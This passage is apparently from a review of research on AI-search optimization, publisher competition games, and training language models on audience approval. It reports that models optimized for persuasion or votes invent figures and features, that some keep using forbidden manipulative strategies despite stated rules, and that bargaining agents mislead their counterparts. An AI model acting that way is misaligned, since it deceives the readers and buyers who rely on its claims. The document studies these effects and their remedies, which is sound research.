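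Much of the industry's advice concerns page features such as lists of frequently asked questions. Pages with such a list had 18% more citations than pages without one. But heavily cited websites use these lists more, and when Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website, the advantage disappeared. The same was true of summary boxes, author details and page speed. Pages did have more citations when their title or a paragraph closely matched the questions people ask. A publisher who copies the winner, as the students did in the ranking competitions, could therefore make its pages look like everyone else's and gain nothing.

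Any gains also come partly at other publishers' expense. Aggarwal and others, whose study gave the field its name, measured each page's share of an answer built from five pages, and the five shares add up to one. Martinez reports that adding references raised the fifth-placed page's share by 115% and cut the first-placed page's share by 30%. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested several publishers using the same rewriting methods at once. Most of the methods barely worked, and the gains shrank as more publishers adopted them.

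Getting cited can be easy where there is little competition. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a test in which researchers invented a concept that had no presence on the web and published posts about it. Within seven days, eight of ten AI search platforms cited the posts. But the choice of website mattered a great deal. In another test, articles on a self-hosted blog went uncited for a week even after 40 posts.

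### Twenty rounds of chasing the winners

Most of these studies look at one round of rewriting. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated what happens to a whole collection of pages when their authors keep adjusting to the same ranker. They took documents from C-SEO Bench in six domains, with 20 queries in each and five to ten documents per query. Each round goes as follows:

1. **Rank.** Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, ranks the documents for each query five times in shuffled order, and the program averages the results.
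2. **Find the winners' features.** The program measures 25 features of every document, such as its length, number of headings and density of citations. A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, picks the five that best separate the top 10% of documents from the rest.
3. **Rewrite.** OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rewrites a random 29% or so of the losing documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' average. Its instructions are to keep the facts and the approximate length.
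4. **Evaluate.** Every five rounds, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scores each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The three roles use models from three different companies so that no model judges its own writing. Gao and colleagues also checked that rank is a fair stand-in for citation. When the ranker wrote answers with citations, it had ranked a cited document above an uncited one about 85% of the time.

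Since the rewriter moves documents towards the winners by design, the interesting question is whether the winners' features remain a sign of quality. Gao and colleagues measure this with a rank correlation between a document's closeness to the winners' profile and its quality score. It would be 1 if the documents closest to the profile were always the best, and 0 if closeness had nothing to do with quality. These are the averages over five runs, before any rewriting and after 20 rounds:

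| Domain | Alignment with quality | Average quality | Similarity between documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.731 → 0.720 |
| Video games | 0.129 → 0.062 | 2.27 → 2.23 | 0.334 → 0.348 |
| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | 3.02 → 2.84 | 0.406 → 0.419 |
| Web questions | 0.202 → 0.095 | 2.91 → 2.83 | 0.513 → 0.517 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 2.20 → 2.19 | 0.517 → 0.524 |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 3.03 → 3.03 | 0.626 → 0.628 |

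Alignment fell in all six domains, by 0.018 to 0.107, so looking like a winner became a weaker sign of a document's quality. Quality itself mostly held steady, with a small rise in retail and a larger fall in books.

However, the alignment was weak to begin with and did not fall smoothly. In the news domain it was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start, and 0.060 five rounds later. The winners' profile also rests on little data. Each domain has only 100 to 200 documents, so the regression has to choose among 25 features using 10 to 20 winners.

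Although the H in CHASE stands for homogenization, the similarity between documents barely changed. This may be partly because the measure compares embeddings, which can miss convergence in layout or tone, and because the rewriter was instructed to keep the facts unchanged.

Gao and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, nobody rewrote anything and similarity did not change, which confirms that repeated ranking doesn't change the documents by itself. In the second, GPT-5.4-mini rewrote documents towards randomly chosen features. Alignment changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main runs. This suggests that alignment fell in the main runs mainly because documents were rewritten towards the winners' features, rather than because they were rewritten at all. The debate figure is the least convincing, because alignment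 in that control started at 0.009 and had little room to fall.

Three people also rated a sample of 60 documents. Their ratings agreed reasonably well with each other and moderately with Claude's (correlation 0.58), and supported the finding that quality changed less than alignment did. A separate audit by another Claude model found invented content in 3.4% of 3,472 rewrites, and this did not get worse over the rounds.

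Gao and colleagues describe the simulation as a stress test, not a model of equilibrium. It shows how a ranking signal holds up under 20 rounds of rewriting. The simulated authors respond only to the latest ranking and never consider what their rivals will do next. The ranker never changes, though a real search company would probably retrain it or penalise the tricks. Rewriting is free, and the simulation picks rewriters at random, regardless of whether earlier rewrites helped them. Because authors cannot choose to leave their pages alone, the simulation cannot show where the competition would settle.

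### When each publisher can undercut the other

To find a resting point, a model has to let publishers weigh a citation against the cost of winning it. Dekel and colleagues do this with a game in which publisher i chooses a document xᵢ, a point in embedding space, and earns

uᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ d(xᵢ, xᵢ⁰)

Here rᵢ is the publisher's share of the citations. The second term is the penalty for content drift, where xᵢ⁰ is the original document, d is squared distance and λᵢ is how much the publisher minds drifting.

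The engine's answer is also a point, and documents closer to it are more likely to be cited. In traditional search, publishers try to match a fixed query. Here the answer combines the engine's own position with the average of the documents it uses, so publishers can shift the answer by changing their documents.

Suppose the answer is the average of three documents at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and only the closest document is cited. Publisher 1 moves from 0.5 to 0.65, halfway between the other two. The average becomes 0.65, so publisher 1 wins the citation. Publisher 2 then moves to 0.675, halfway between its rivals, and the average becomes 0.675. Dekel and colleagues proved that publishers can keep gaining from moves like these forever. In this example the documents bunch up around 0.67, whatever the user asked and even if all three publishers would have preferred 0.5.

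Competition can be endless even with a fixed target. Let the target be 0, with original documents at 0.4 for publisher 1 and 0.6 for publisher 2. The closest document wins a citation worth 1, and moving costs 4 times the squared distance from the original. If publishers move in steps of 0.01 and always make their most profitable move, this is what happens:

| Move | Publisher 1 is at | Publisher 2 is at | 1's payoff | 2's payoff |
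|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start at home | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 undercuts | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 1 answers | 0.38 | 0.39 | 1.00 | −0.18 |
| … | | | | |
| 2 undercuts for the last time | 0.12 | 0.11 | −0.31 | 0.04 |
| 1 answers | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.64 | −0.96 |
| 2 gives up and goes home | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1 goes home too | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |

Publisher 2 won't go below 0.1, where it is 0.5 away from its original and the penalty of 4 × 0.25 = 1 equals the value of the citation. Publisher 1's original is closer to 0, so it can move all the way there without the penalty exceeding that value, and it wins the citation. Publisher 2 then returns to its original. Publisher 1 no longer has a reason to keep a document it likes less than its original, so it returns too, and publisher 2 can move below it again. This cycle takes 32 moves and repeats indefinitely.

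### Citation rules that guarantee an end

Some games rule out such cycles because one function keeps track of everybody's incentives. In a *potential game*, there is a function φ of all the documents such that whenever one publisher changes its document, φ changes by exactly as much as that publisher's payoff:

φ(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) − φ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ)

Every profitable move therefore raises φ. If publishers move only for gains above some small minimum, φ rises by at least that much each time, and since it has an upper limit, the moves must stop. Monderer and Shapley proved this in 1996. The cycle above can't occur in a potential game, because every move in it raises the mover's payoff, so φ would have to be higher at the end than at the start, even though the documents are the same.

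Dekel and colleagues looked for citation rules that create a potential game, and found one in a linear rule that Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023), in *The Search for Stability*, had devised for ordinary search. Each publisher gets an equal share, plus or minus an amount proportional to how much closer to the target it is than its rivals are on average. In the two-publisher example, the steepest version of the rule gives publisher 1 a share of

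½ + ½(x₂² − x₁²)

and publisher 2 the rest. The potential function is then

φ = −½(x₁² + x₂²) − 4(x₁ − 0.4)² − 4(x₂ − 0.6)²

If publisher 1 moves from 0.40 to 0.36, its payoff and φ both rise by 0.0088. Both publishers stop where φ is highest, with publisher 1 at 0.36 and publisher 2 at 0.53. Under this rule, a publisher's best position doesn't depend on its rival's, so neither has to guess what the other will do. A small improvement earns a small gain, so neither can take everything by moving slightly closer.

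With a moving target, the guarantee holds only if the engine builds its answer from every publisher's document. If it uses only the few documents closest to the question, a small edit can move a publisher into or out of that group. For this case, Dekel and colleagues constructed an eight-step cycle among three publishers under the linear rule. The softmax rule can also produce cycles when its temperature is low enough. Under winner-takes-all, they found games with no pure equilibrium, whether or not the engine uses every document.

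AI search engines pick a couple of dozen pages from the whole web, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The guarantee better fits a narrow subject with a handful of publishers, or a service that draws on a fixed set of sources.

### Stability and welfare

A stable rule isn't necessarily a better one. The two publishers in the price war show why. The table compares a rule that ignores relevance and splits citations equally, the linear rule, and winner-takes-all averaged over its 32-move cycle:

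| Citation rule | Does it settle? | Average distance of the cited document from the target | Publishers' combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | Yes | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Linear | Yes | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Winner-takes-all | No | 0.25 | 0.39 |

Users get the most relevant documents, by a clear margin, when publishers compete without ever settling on a strategy, but publishers are worse off. Under the stable rules, publishers barely depart from what they wanted to write, and users get less relevant documents.

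The simulations by Dekel and colleagues followed this pattern. Each setting had five publishers and was run 500 times for up to 1,000 rounds. When the engine used every document, the linear rule and the softmax settled every time. Winner-takes-all almost never settled, yet it usually produced more relevant answers and citations. Its answers were less relevant, however, when the engine only averaged the publishers' documents and added nothing of its own. Publishers did worst under winner-takes-all and best under the softmax.

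Using more documents in each answer made the competition more likely to settle and left publishers better off, but beyond two documents it made the answers less relevant, because weaker documents then influenced them. Winner-takes-all was the best rule when the designer gave publishers' interests little weight, the softmax when the designer gave them a lot, and the linear rule when the weights were fairly even.

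Madmon and colleagues had reached a different conclusion with a fixed target. In their simulations, the market settled in almost every run under the softmax, which also served users better than winner-takes-all, so they argued that instability harms users in the long run. It isn't clear why the results differ. Dekel and colleagues' ordering of the rules mostly held when they varied the number of publishers, the penalty for moving and the length of the embeddings. Given these conflicting results, a platform can't assume that a settled market serves its users well.

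All of this depends on publishers wanting to keep d(xᵢ, xᵢ⁰) small. A person who cares about an article may well resent having to change it. An AI agent instructed only to get cited has no such attachment unless its owner builds one in, so its λᵢ is close to zero. In the two-publisher example, both documents would then move all the way to the target and stay there, even under winner-takes-all. The user would get exactly what they asked for, but both publishers would be saying the same thing.

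### Rewarding facts the engine can check

In these models, moving a document closer to the target always makes it more useful, but real pages can also win citations by making things up. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, simulated a publisher and a platform that adapt to each other over five rounds. The publisher rewrites its pages with an automatic tool called AutoGEO. The platform studies the rewrites and warns the answer-writing model about manipulative ones. On shopping queries, the rewritten pages accumulated unsupported claims, and both the pages and the answers ended up worse than with no rewriting.

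Quality mostly held up in CHASE, where the rewriter had instructions not to invent facts. The two simulations also differ in other ways, but an agent's instructions may matter as much as the ranking rule.

Xu and colleagues also give a reason penalties alone tend to fail. Good and manipulative pages often share stylistic features, such as clear headings and confident summaries. A platform that penalises these features also pushes down good pages, so its best penalty gets lighter as the overlap grows. Past a certain overlap, the platform does best not to penalise at all.

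They propose instead to reward publishers for facts as well as penalise tricks. A language model compares each rewritten page with its earlier version and counts the facts that the earlier version supports and the rewrite makes easier to find. For a pair of earbuds, these might be battery life, sweat resistance and weight. Phrases such as "expert-recommended" get no credit if the earlier version doesn't back them up. The platform subtracts a capped credit for these facts from the page's suspicion score, then places pages with lower scores earlier in the list that the answering model reads.

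Both parts were necessary. Without the penalty, publishers collected the reward and kept manipulating. The benefit disappeared when the platform gave the answering model the same information as text without reordering the pages. This is consistent with Chen and Koudas's finding that sources at the top of the list have an advantage.

The paper's headline measure makes the method look stronger than the evidence warrants. It adds the share of the rewrites' visibility that the defence removes to the change in the publisher's visibility compared with no rewriting. If a is the proportion by which rewriting would raise visibility without any defence, and w is the proportion by which it does so with the defence, the sum works out as

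a(1 + w) / (1 + a)

This is zero whenever a is zero, however good the defence is, so much of a high score reflects how well the rewrites would have done anyway. The direct quality ratings are more informative, and they show a modest gain. Rewritten pages averaged 0.760 with the reward, compared with 0.724 to 0.741 under three other defences. The answers averaged 0.520 with the reward, compared with 0.506 to 0.515 under the others.

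The reward remained fairly effective when Xu and colleagues told the publisher exactly how it worked. The publisher's attempts to exploit it lowered the headline score, but the score stayed well above the one for warnings alone. Letting the platform check facts against outside pages worked badly because the publisher could create a page that supported its own made-up claims. Checking against the page's earlier version avoids that problem, but a false claim already on the page would pass, and a new page can't earn the reward because it has no earlier version.

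## Training language models on audience approval

A producer can optimize for readers instead of the ranker by training a model on whichever of its messages readers like best. El and Zou, in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with a simulated audience, then checked how often the trained models made things up. They posted the paper in October 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. The linguistics blog Language Log, in *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025), traced the name to Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", about competitions that push everyone into doing something harmful.

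### Learning from votes

The writers were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two open models with 8 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. Each model wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. The prompts asked for persuasive text that stayed faithful to the source. Training went as follows:

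1. The model writes two messages from the same source.
2. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, reads both messages while playing each of 20 film characters in turn, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each character it writes down some thoughts and picks a message.
3. The message with more votes wins.
4. El and Zou fine-tune the writer on the results, in a single pass through the data.

They compared two ways of doing the last step. *Rejection fine-tuning* throws away the losing messages and trains the model to write the winners. *Text feedback* also trains the model to predict the characters' thoughts about the two messages. A vote shows only which message won, but the thoughts may include what made it appealing. El and Zou caution that text feedback might simply teach the model the simulated audience's style.

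Each trained model then competed against its untrained self. These are the percentage points by which it beat 50%, the share of votes that two identical models would each get:

| Task | Qwen, winners only | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, winners only | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Elections | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Social media | 5.4 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

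A gain of 7.5 means winning 57.5% of comparisons and losing 42.5%. El and Zou call these gains increases in sales, vote share and engagement, but the study measured only which of two messages GPT-4o-mini preferred.

### Gains and harms

To measure harm, a larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, answered a yes-or-no question about each message. These are the percentages of messages that it flagged:

| Harm | Model | Untrained | Winners only | Text feedback |
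|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales pitch | Qwen | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| | Llama | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Election disinformation | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric | Qwen | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| | Llama | 23.0 | 24.4 | 25.0 |
| Social media disinformation | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
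| | Llama | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

After training, harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The most quoted result is that the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, but was still higher than Qwen's.

"Disinformation" here means a number or statistic that is missing from the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave 80. This test would flag a correct figure that the model remembered from elsewhere and miss a false claim that contains no number. The populism question is about charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken", so it measures a style that a candidate might sincerely use. People who labelled 100 of the messages agreed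 with GPT-4o on 88. That is decent agreement, but when a harm appears in only one or two messages per hundred, a small rate of false alarms could account for many of the cases found.

The abstract also pairs some gains and harms from different training runs. El and Zou set a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% comes from Llama trained on winners only, whose deceptive pitches rose by 5.7%, and the 14.0% comes from Llama trained with text feedback, which gained 5.9 points. For elections, the 4.9% gain is from Llama with text feedback, but the 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism are from Qwen trained on winners only, which gained 2.4 points. Llama's own increases were 26.2% and 8.5%. The social media figures match, since all three come from Qwen with text feedback. The ICML abstract repeats these numbers. Readers can't use the headline figures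 to work out how much harm comes with a given gain, though the mismatches don't consistently exaggerate the harm.

A reader commenting on Language Log complained, with some justification, about the "spurious precision" of these percentages. The sales rates are all multiples of 1/1,024, so each sales run apparently covered 1,024 messages. In the three runs, GPT-4o flagged 11, 7 and 10 pitches from the untrained Qwen as deceptive, and 10, 15 and 14 after training with text feedback, which is the 39.6% increase. Qwen gained almost no votes in this task, so the extra deception, if it is real, did not help it.

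### A second audience

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won votes about as easily as before, or more easily. On average, populism rose by 19.3% and deceptive marketing by 18.0%, election disinformation didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%. Social media disinformation rose by 9.2% on average, but only because it rose by 77.4% for Qwen with text feedback. It fell in the other three combinations of model and training method. El and Zou conclude that the findings on populism and misrepresentation are robust and that the other harms depend on how the audience is described.

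The rates for the untrained models are a reason for further caution. The writers' prompts don't describe the audience, so an untrained model should behave similarly in both versions. Yet Qwen's rate of social media disinformation before training was 1.66% in the first version and 2.70% in the second, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. Perhaps the two versions used different articles. These differences are comparable in size to several of the effects of training.

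### Why approval might reward invention

El and Zou's explanation is that the most effective message is not always the most honest one, and that training on approval rewards an effective message whether or not it is honest. The simulated audience sees two messages but not the source material. When the trained model described a watch case as "silicone", a material the product listing never mentioned, the simulated shoppers could not check the claim against the listing.

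Even a small audience preference for invented details can make them much more common if training is repeated. Suppose 5% of a model's messages contain an invented detail, and such a message beats a plain one 60% of the time. If messages are paired at random, exactly one message has an invention in 9.5% of pairs, and both do in 0.25%. Inventions then appear in 0.095 × 0.6 + 0.0025, or about 6%, of the winning messages. If the model learned to imitate the winners perfectly and the process were repeated, that share would reach about 25% after ten rounds.

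But this arithmetic can't fully account for Qwen's social media posts. Picking the better of two messages can at most double the share of messages with a given feature, here from 1.66% to about 3.3%. Qwen reached 4.0% with winners only and 4.8% with text feedback. Either 1.66% understates the true starting rate, or Qwen learned something broader than copying its winners, such as a punchier style that tends to include more figures.

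Side effects of this kind occur elsewhere. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) fine-tuned a model on examples of harmless persuasion and found that it began persuading people towards harmful positions too. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), a simulated market rewarded agents for one trait, and a second, unrewarded trait changed with it because the two were correlated in the underlying model. Those agents received no feedback and didn't know which trait the market rewarded, so strategy can't explain the change.

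Experiments with real people also link persuasiveness to inaccuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different prompts made them up to 27% more so. Where these methods increased persuasion, they systematically reduced accuracy. The experiments measured changes of opinion in conversation, not likes on posts. The freelance writers whom Serra-Garcia paid for clicks and shares left out information but didn't make more false statements, so models may be more prone than people to making things up.

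Fine-tuning on selected text seems to be enough to make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on persuasive arguments raised the average change in readers' attitudes by 0.3 standard deviations, and further training on preferences added nothing. El and Zou's runs each took one or two hours on a single graphics processor, so almost any firm could afford similar training.

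### One round is not a race

El and Zou tested each trained model against its own untrained version, which never responds, so their experiment does not include the "race to the bottom" described in the abstract. The results show how a race could start. If one of two influencers trains Qwen with text feedback on social media posts, it wins 57.5% of the votes. If both do, they return to 50% each, and both invent figures in 4.8% of posts. Neither gains by stopping alone. El and Zou did not test whether disinformation would increase, level off or reverse with further rounds, so the results provide no evidence about an equilibrium.

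The other weak point is the simulated audience. The newsletter article *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* calls the use of a few model-based characters to stand in for large human audiences a significant limitation. El and Zou did test one model on people. They recruited 40 participants online, of whom 38 passed the attention checks, and showed them pairs of sales pitches for 49 products. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made up to 25 of them, so it overstates how certain the result is. The participants also saw only the pitches and never received the products, so they could not find out, for example, that a watch case was not silicone.

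The closest experiment on a game with two trained sides is about bargaining. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had a buyer and a seller, each with a private limit, exchange messages and price offers. Off-the-shelf models that knew the other side's limit often misled the other side about their own, but gained nothing by it because they opened too softly and conceded too much. Reinforcement learning on profit made Qwen3-8B a stronger but less honest bargainer. Training the buyer and seller together led to aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller, and total welfare was lower than with untrained agents. Since any deal in this game produces the same total gain whatever the price, the loss must come from talks that ended without a deal.

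Competition doesn't always favour bad behaviour, however. *MemeEconomy* (2026) reports a tournament in which ten agents chose what to post and where, competing for karma, the points that users earn on Reddit-style forums. The two agents that made the most harmful choices, both versions of Google's Gemma 3, took the last two places after the forum removed at least a quarter of each one's posts. The three with the fewest harmful choices took the top three places, and nine of the ten would have earned more karma without their harmful choices. With only ten agents, the overall correlation of 0.55 isn't statistically significant by the usual threshold. Still, the difference from El and Zou's setting makes sense, because the forum removed harmful posts, while their simulated shoppers never return a product. Some agents with middling safety records kept making the same choices even after losing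 karma.

### Remedies

El and Zou instructed the models in their prompts to stay faithful to the source, but this didn't prevent them from misrepresenting it. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted their sales and social media tasks for GPT-4o-mini but rejected election content, the most sensitive of the three.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compares several remedies in a setting where invented claims are easier to catch. One model plays the prosecutor in historical trials at London's Old Bailey, with a fixed list of evidence. A second model plays a juror, who reports the probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to raise that probability. With a juror who started at 10%, training increased the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37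 to 0.86 for the larger. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The reward didn't distinguish honest methods from misrepresentation or pressure, so training could settle on whichever was easier to find. The models also got worse at recognising claims they had made up, which suggests that some of these were mistakes rather than deliberate lies.

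The remedies worked to very different degrees:

- Defining the forbidden strategies in the prompt cut their use by 6% and 14% before training. The models went back to them as training went on, even when their written reasoning showed that they knew the rules.
- Fine-tuning on honest examples first, written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, helped more at the start but also wore off.
- Training the models to detect inventions made them almost perfect at it, but they used about as many bad strategies as before.
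- Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each bad strategy more than halved their number. The cost was persuasion, which grew by only about a quarter.

Combining honest examples with the penalty gave the best trade-off. With both, the larger model used 60% fewer bad strategies and became 49% more persuasive, compared with a rise of about 130% with no safeguards. Pressure tactics were easier to remove than distortions of fact. One weakness is that the same model, Qwen3.5-35B, played the juror, counted the bad strategies and supplied the penalty, so a trick that works on that model without being detected would not be penalised.

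A platform usually can't check a message against a list of evidence. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies sellers that invent product features under competitive pressure, on a platform that sees only buyers' complaints. It proposes a penalty that lowers a seller's reputation as complaints mount but ignores a low level of them, so that honest sellers don't suffer for the occasional unfair one. Together with a routine that gets the agents to correct themselves, the penalty closed most of the gap in consumer welfare between this platform and one that knew the truth. The sellers held back from inventing features when doing so lost them sales, but telling them about the penalty in the prompt did not have the same effect.

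Complaints should work better against false claims about goods than against false news, because a buyer finds out what a product is made of when it arrives, but few readers of a post about a bombing will ever check the death toll.

### What a test with a real ranker would need

A ranker that orders posts by predicted likes rewards something close to what El and Zou's audience rewarded, so producers who train on its results face a similar temptation. X's ranker lowers a post's score heavily if it predicts that users will report the post, which could discourage invented claims that readers notice. But a ranker can also show the ones they don't notice to more people. If 5% of posts contain an invented figure and the ranker gives those posts twice the exposure of others, they make up 9.5% of what people see. Tests should therefore measure harm by views as well as by posts.

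A follow-up experiment should also include several producers who train repeatedly against the same ranker, long enough to show whether their content settles, cycles or keeps getting worse. The ranker should retrain on the results, as real rankers do. One group of models should train on randomly chosen messages, because fine-tuning might change a model's habits even if the votes meant nothing. El and Zou compared their trained models only with untrained ones and with each other, so their results don't rule this out. Gao and colleagues used randomly chosen features as the same kind of control for rewritten web pages.

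The audience should be people who can look things up, reply and complain. A platform could pair a small share of its creators with a small share of its users, as in the three-week live test of a ranking method for competing creators. Unlike a simulation, a live test raises the ethical problem of showing people posts that may be false, and the platform might have to fact-check posts before anyone sees them. Fact-checking would protect the participants but also remove some of the invented claims whose success the test is meant to measure.

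## Moltbook, a forum where agents write and vote

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, lets researchers observe agents writing for a voting audience made up mostly of other agents. The site resembles Reddit, with agents posting, commenting and voting in topic communities called submolts. The rules allow people only to read. Votes order the feeds, which readers can sort by Hot, New, Top or amount of discussion. No learned ranker predicts what each reader will like.

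### Who is posting

Agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program installed on the agent owner's computer. The owner installs a file of instructions for Moltbook. The agent then downloads a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and works through it, checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026, *Form Without Function*).

Human owners also prompt much of the activity directly. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to separate human influence from autonomous behaviour, and found that people had started many of the site's viral episodes. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites the peak in activity during North American and European business hours as a sign that people often trigger the posting. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) notes that nothing stops a person from stepping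 in. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public data can't show whether a person, an agent or a simple script runs a given account.

The number of active agents is also much smaller than the number of accounts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts registrations at over 2.6 million by 12 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that about 121,000 accounts posted anything in the first 40 days. Of the accounts with at least five posts or comments, 93% had been inactive for more than two days when that period ended.

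Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. The founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, joined Meta's AI research division, according to Reuters' *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026). Curry (2026), in *Meta Buys AI Social Network Moltbook as Superintelligence Labs Expands*, wrote that it was unclear whether the site would stay open. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, Meta praised Moltbook's "always-on directory" for connecting agents and did not mention the forum's posts. Moltbook was still running under Meta in late 2026, but most of the research covers the six weeks before the sale.

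### Where the votes go

A small share of posts collects most of the votes. Li, Ma and colleagues cite a finding by Wang and others that the top 10% of posts took 96.64% of all upvotes, which implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.87. Votes were somewhat less concentrated over a longer period. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured a Gini coefficient of 0.78 across 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days, which means that the top 10% had at most 88% of upvotes. In their data, 54% of posts and 97% of comments received no upvotes.

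*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) found that the top 1% of authors wrote 47.7% of the content on Moltbook, compared with 13.5% on Reddit. Attention is even more unequal, and *Let There Be Claws* found that accounts that arrived early received a disproportionate share of it.

The votes are a poor indicator of what agents wrote. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the correlation between a post's length and its upvotes was only 0.06. The number of comments correlated more strongly with upvotes, at 0.32, probably because posts with early votes appear higher in the feed and so attract more of both. The account with the highest karma, a score based on votes, had 235,000 points and only four posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues think something other than participation produced such scores.

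Agents almost never downvote posts. Downvotes came to 0.6% of upvotes, whereas on Reddit they typically make up 10 to 20% of votes. A ranking based on these votes can raise a post but will rarely lower one. The ten accounts that posted the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

The checklist prompted agents to comment but for weeks had no step for upvoting, and one post with a recorded 99,463 comments had two upvotes. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* found more generally that a post with twice the discussion gets less than twice the upvotes. This pattern held among posts of the same age and authors of similar standing.

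### Repetitive, but not increasingly so

Much of the text on Moltbook is repetitive. Brach and colleagues counted 170,419 distinct words among 23.2 million, a ratio of 0.007. The ratio alone is weak evidence of repetition because any large body of text reuses common words, and 43% of the distinct words appeared only once, which is typical of ordinary language.

Templated posts are clearer evidence. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that 57.2% of about a million posts were near-identical commands for creating units of a cryptocurrency token. Agents posted 356,389 of these commands on 9 February alone, 96% of that day's posts.

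Moltbook's communities specialized little by topic. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted posts into 13 topics and found that 92.5% of communities with at least ten posts contained a broad mix. The chess community's posts covered many subjects but not chess. Moltbook had over a hundred thousand producers, enough to fill the niches in the earlier sport and chess feed, but its niches stayed unfilled because agents were not choosing topics to win readers with particular tastes.

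In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether Moltbook posts became more alike over time. They embedded every post and compared the embeddings within and across days. The average embedding settled quickly and then hardly changed, while individual posts stayed varied. Each post's similarity to its ten nearest neighbours rose for about three days and then levelled off. A day on which 96% of posts were minting commands should have produced a large spike in that similarity. They describe no such spike, so their sample probably contained few of those posts.

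### Whether agents adapt to approval

El and Zou trained their models on votes. An agent on Moltbook can adapt without retraining, but only through what it reads, such as the feed, its own scores and any notes it keeps. Two studies tested whether agents do this, and their results appear to conflict.

Feng and colleagues used the persona, a short description on each agent's profile, as a stand-in for what the agent would write without social pressure. For 9,214 agents that had a persona and at least three posts, they compared the embedding of the persona with the embeddings of posts written before and after the agent's most upvoted post. Average similarity to the persona fell from 0.345 before that post to 0.256 after it, and similarity fell for 71% of agents. The drop tended to be larger for agents with higher-scoring posts.

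Li and colleagues instead asked whether agents move towards whatever scored well. They divided each agent's posts into successive blocks of ten and picked out the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring posts in each block. They then calculated

net progress = [d(next, low) − d(now, low)] − [d(next, high) − d(now, high)]

where d is the distance between average embeddings, "now" is the current block and "next" is the one after it. If the next ten posts are 0.02 further from the low-scoring posts and 0.05 closer to the high-scoring ones, net progress is 0.07. An agent that learns from votes should have a positive score.

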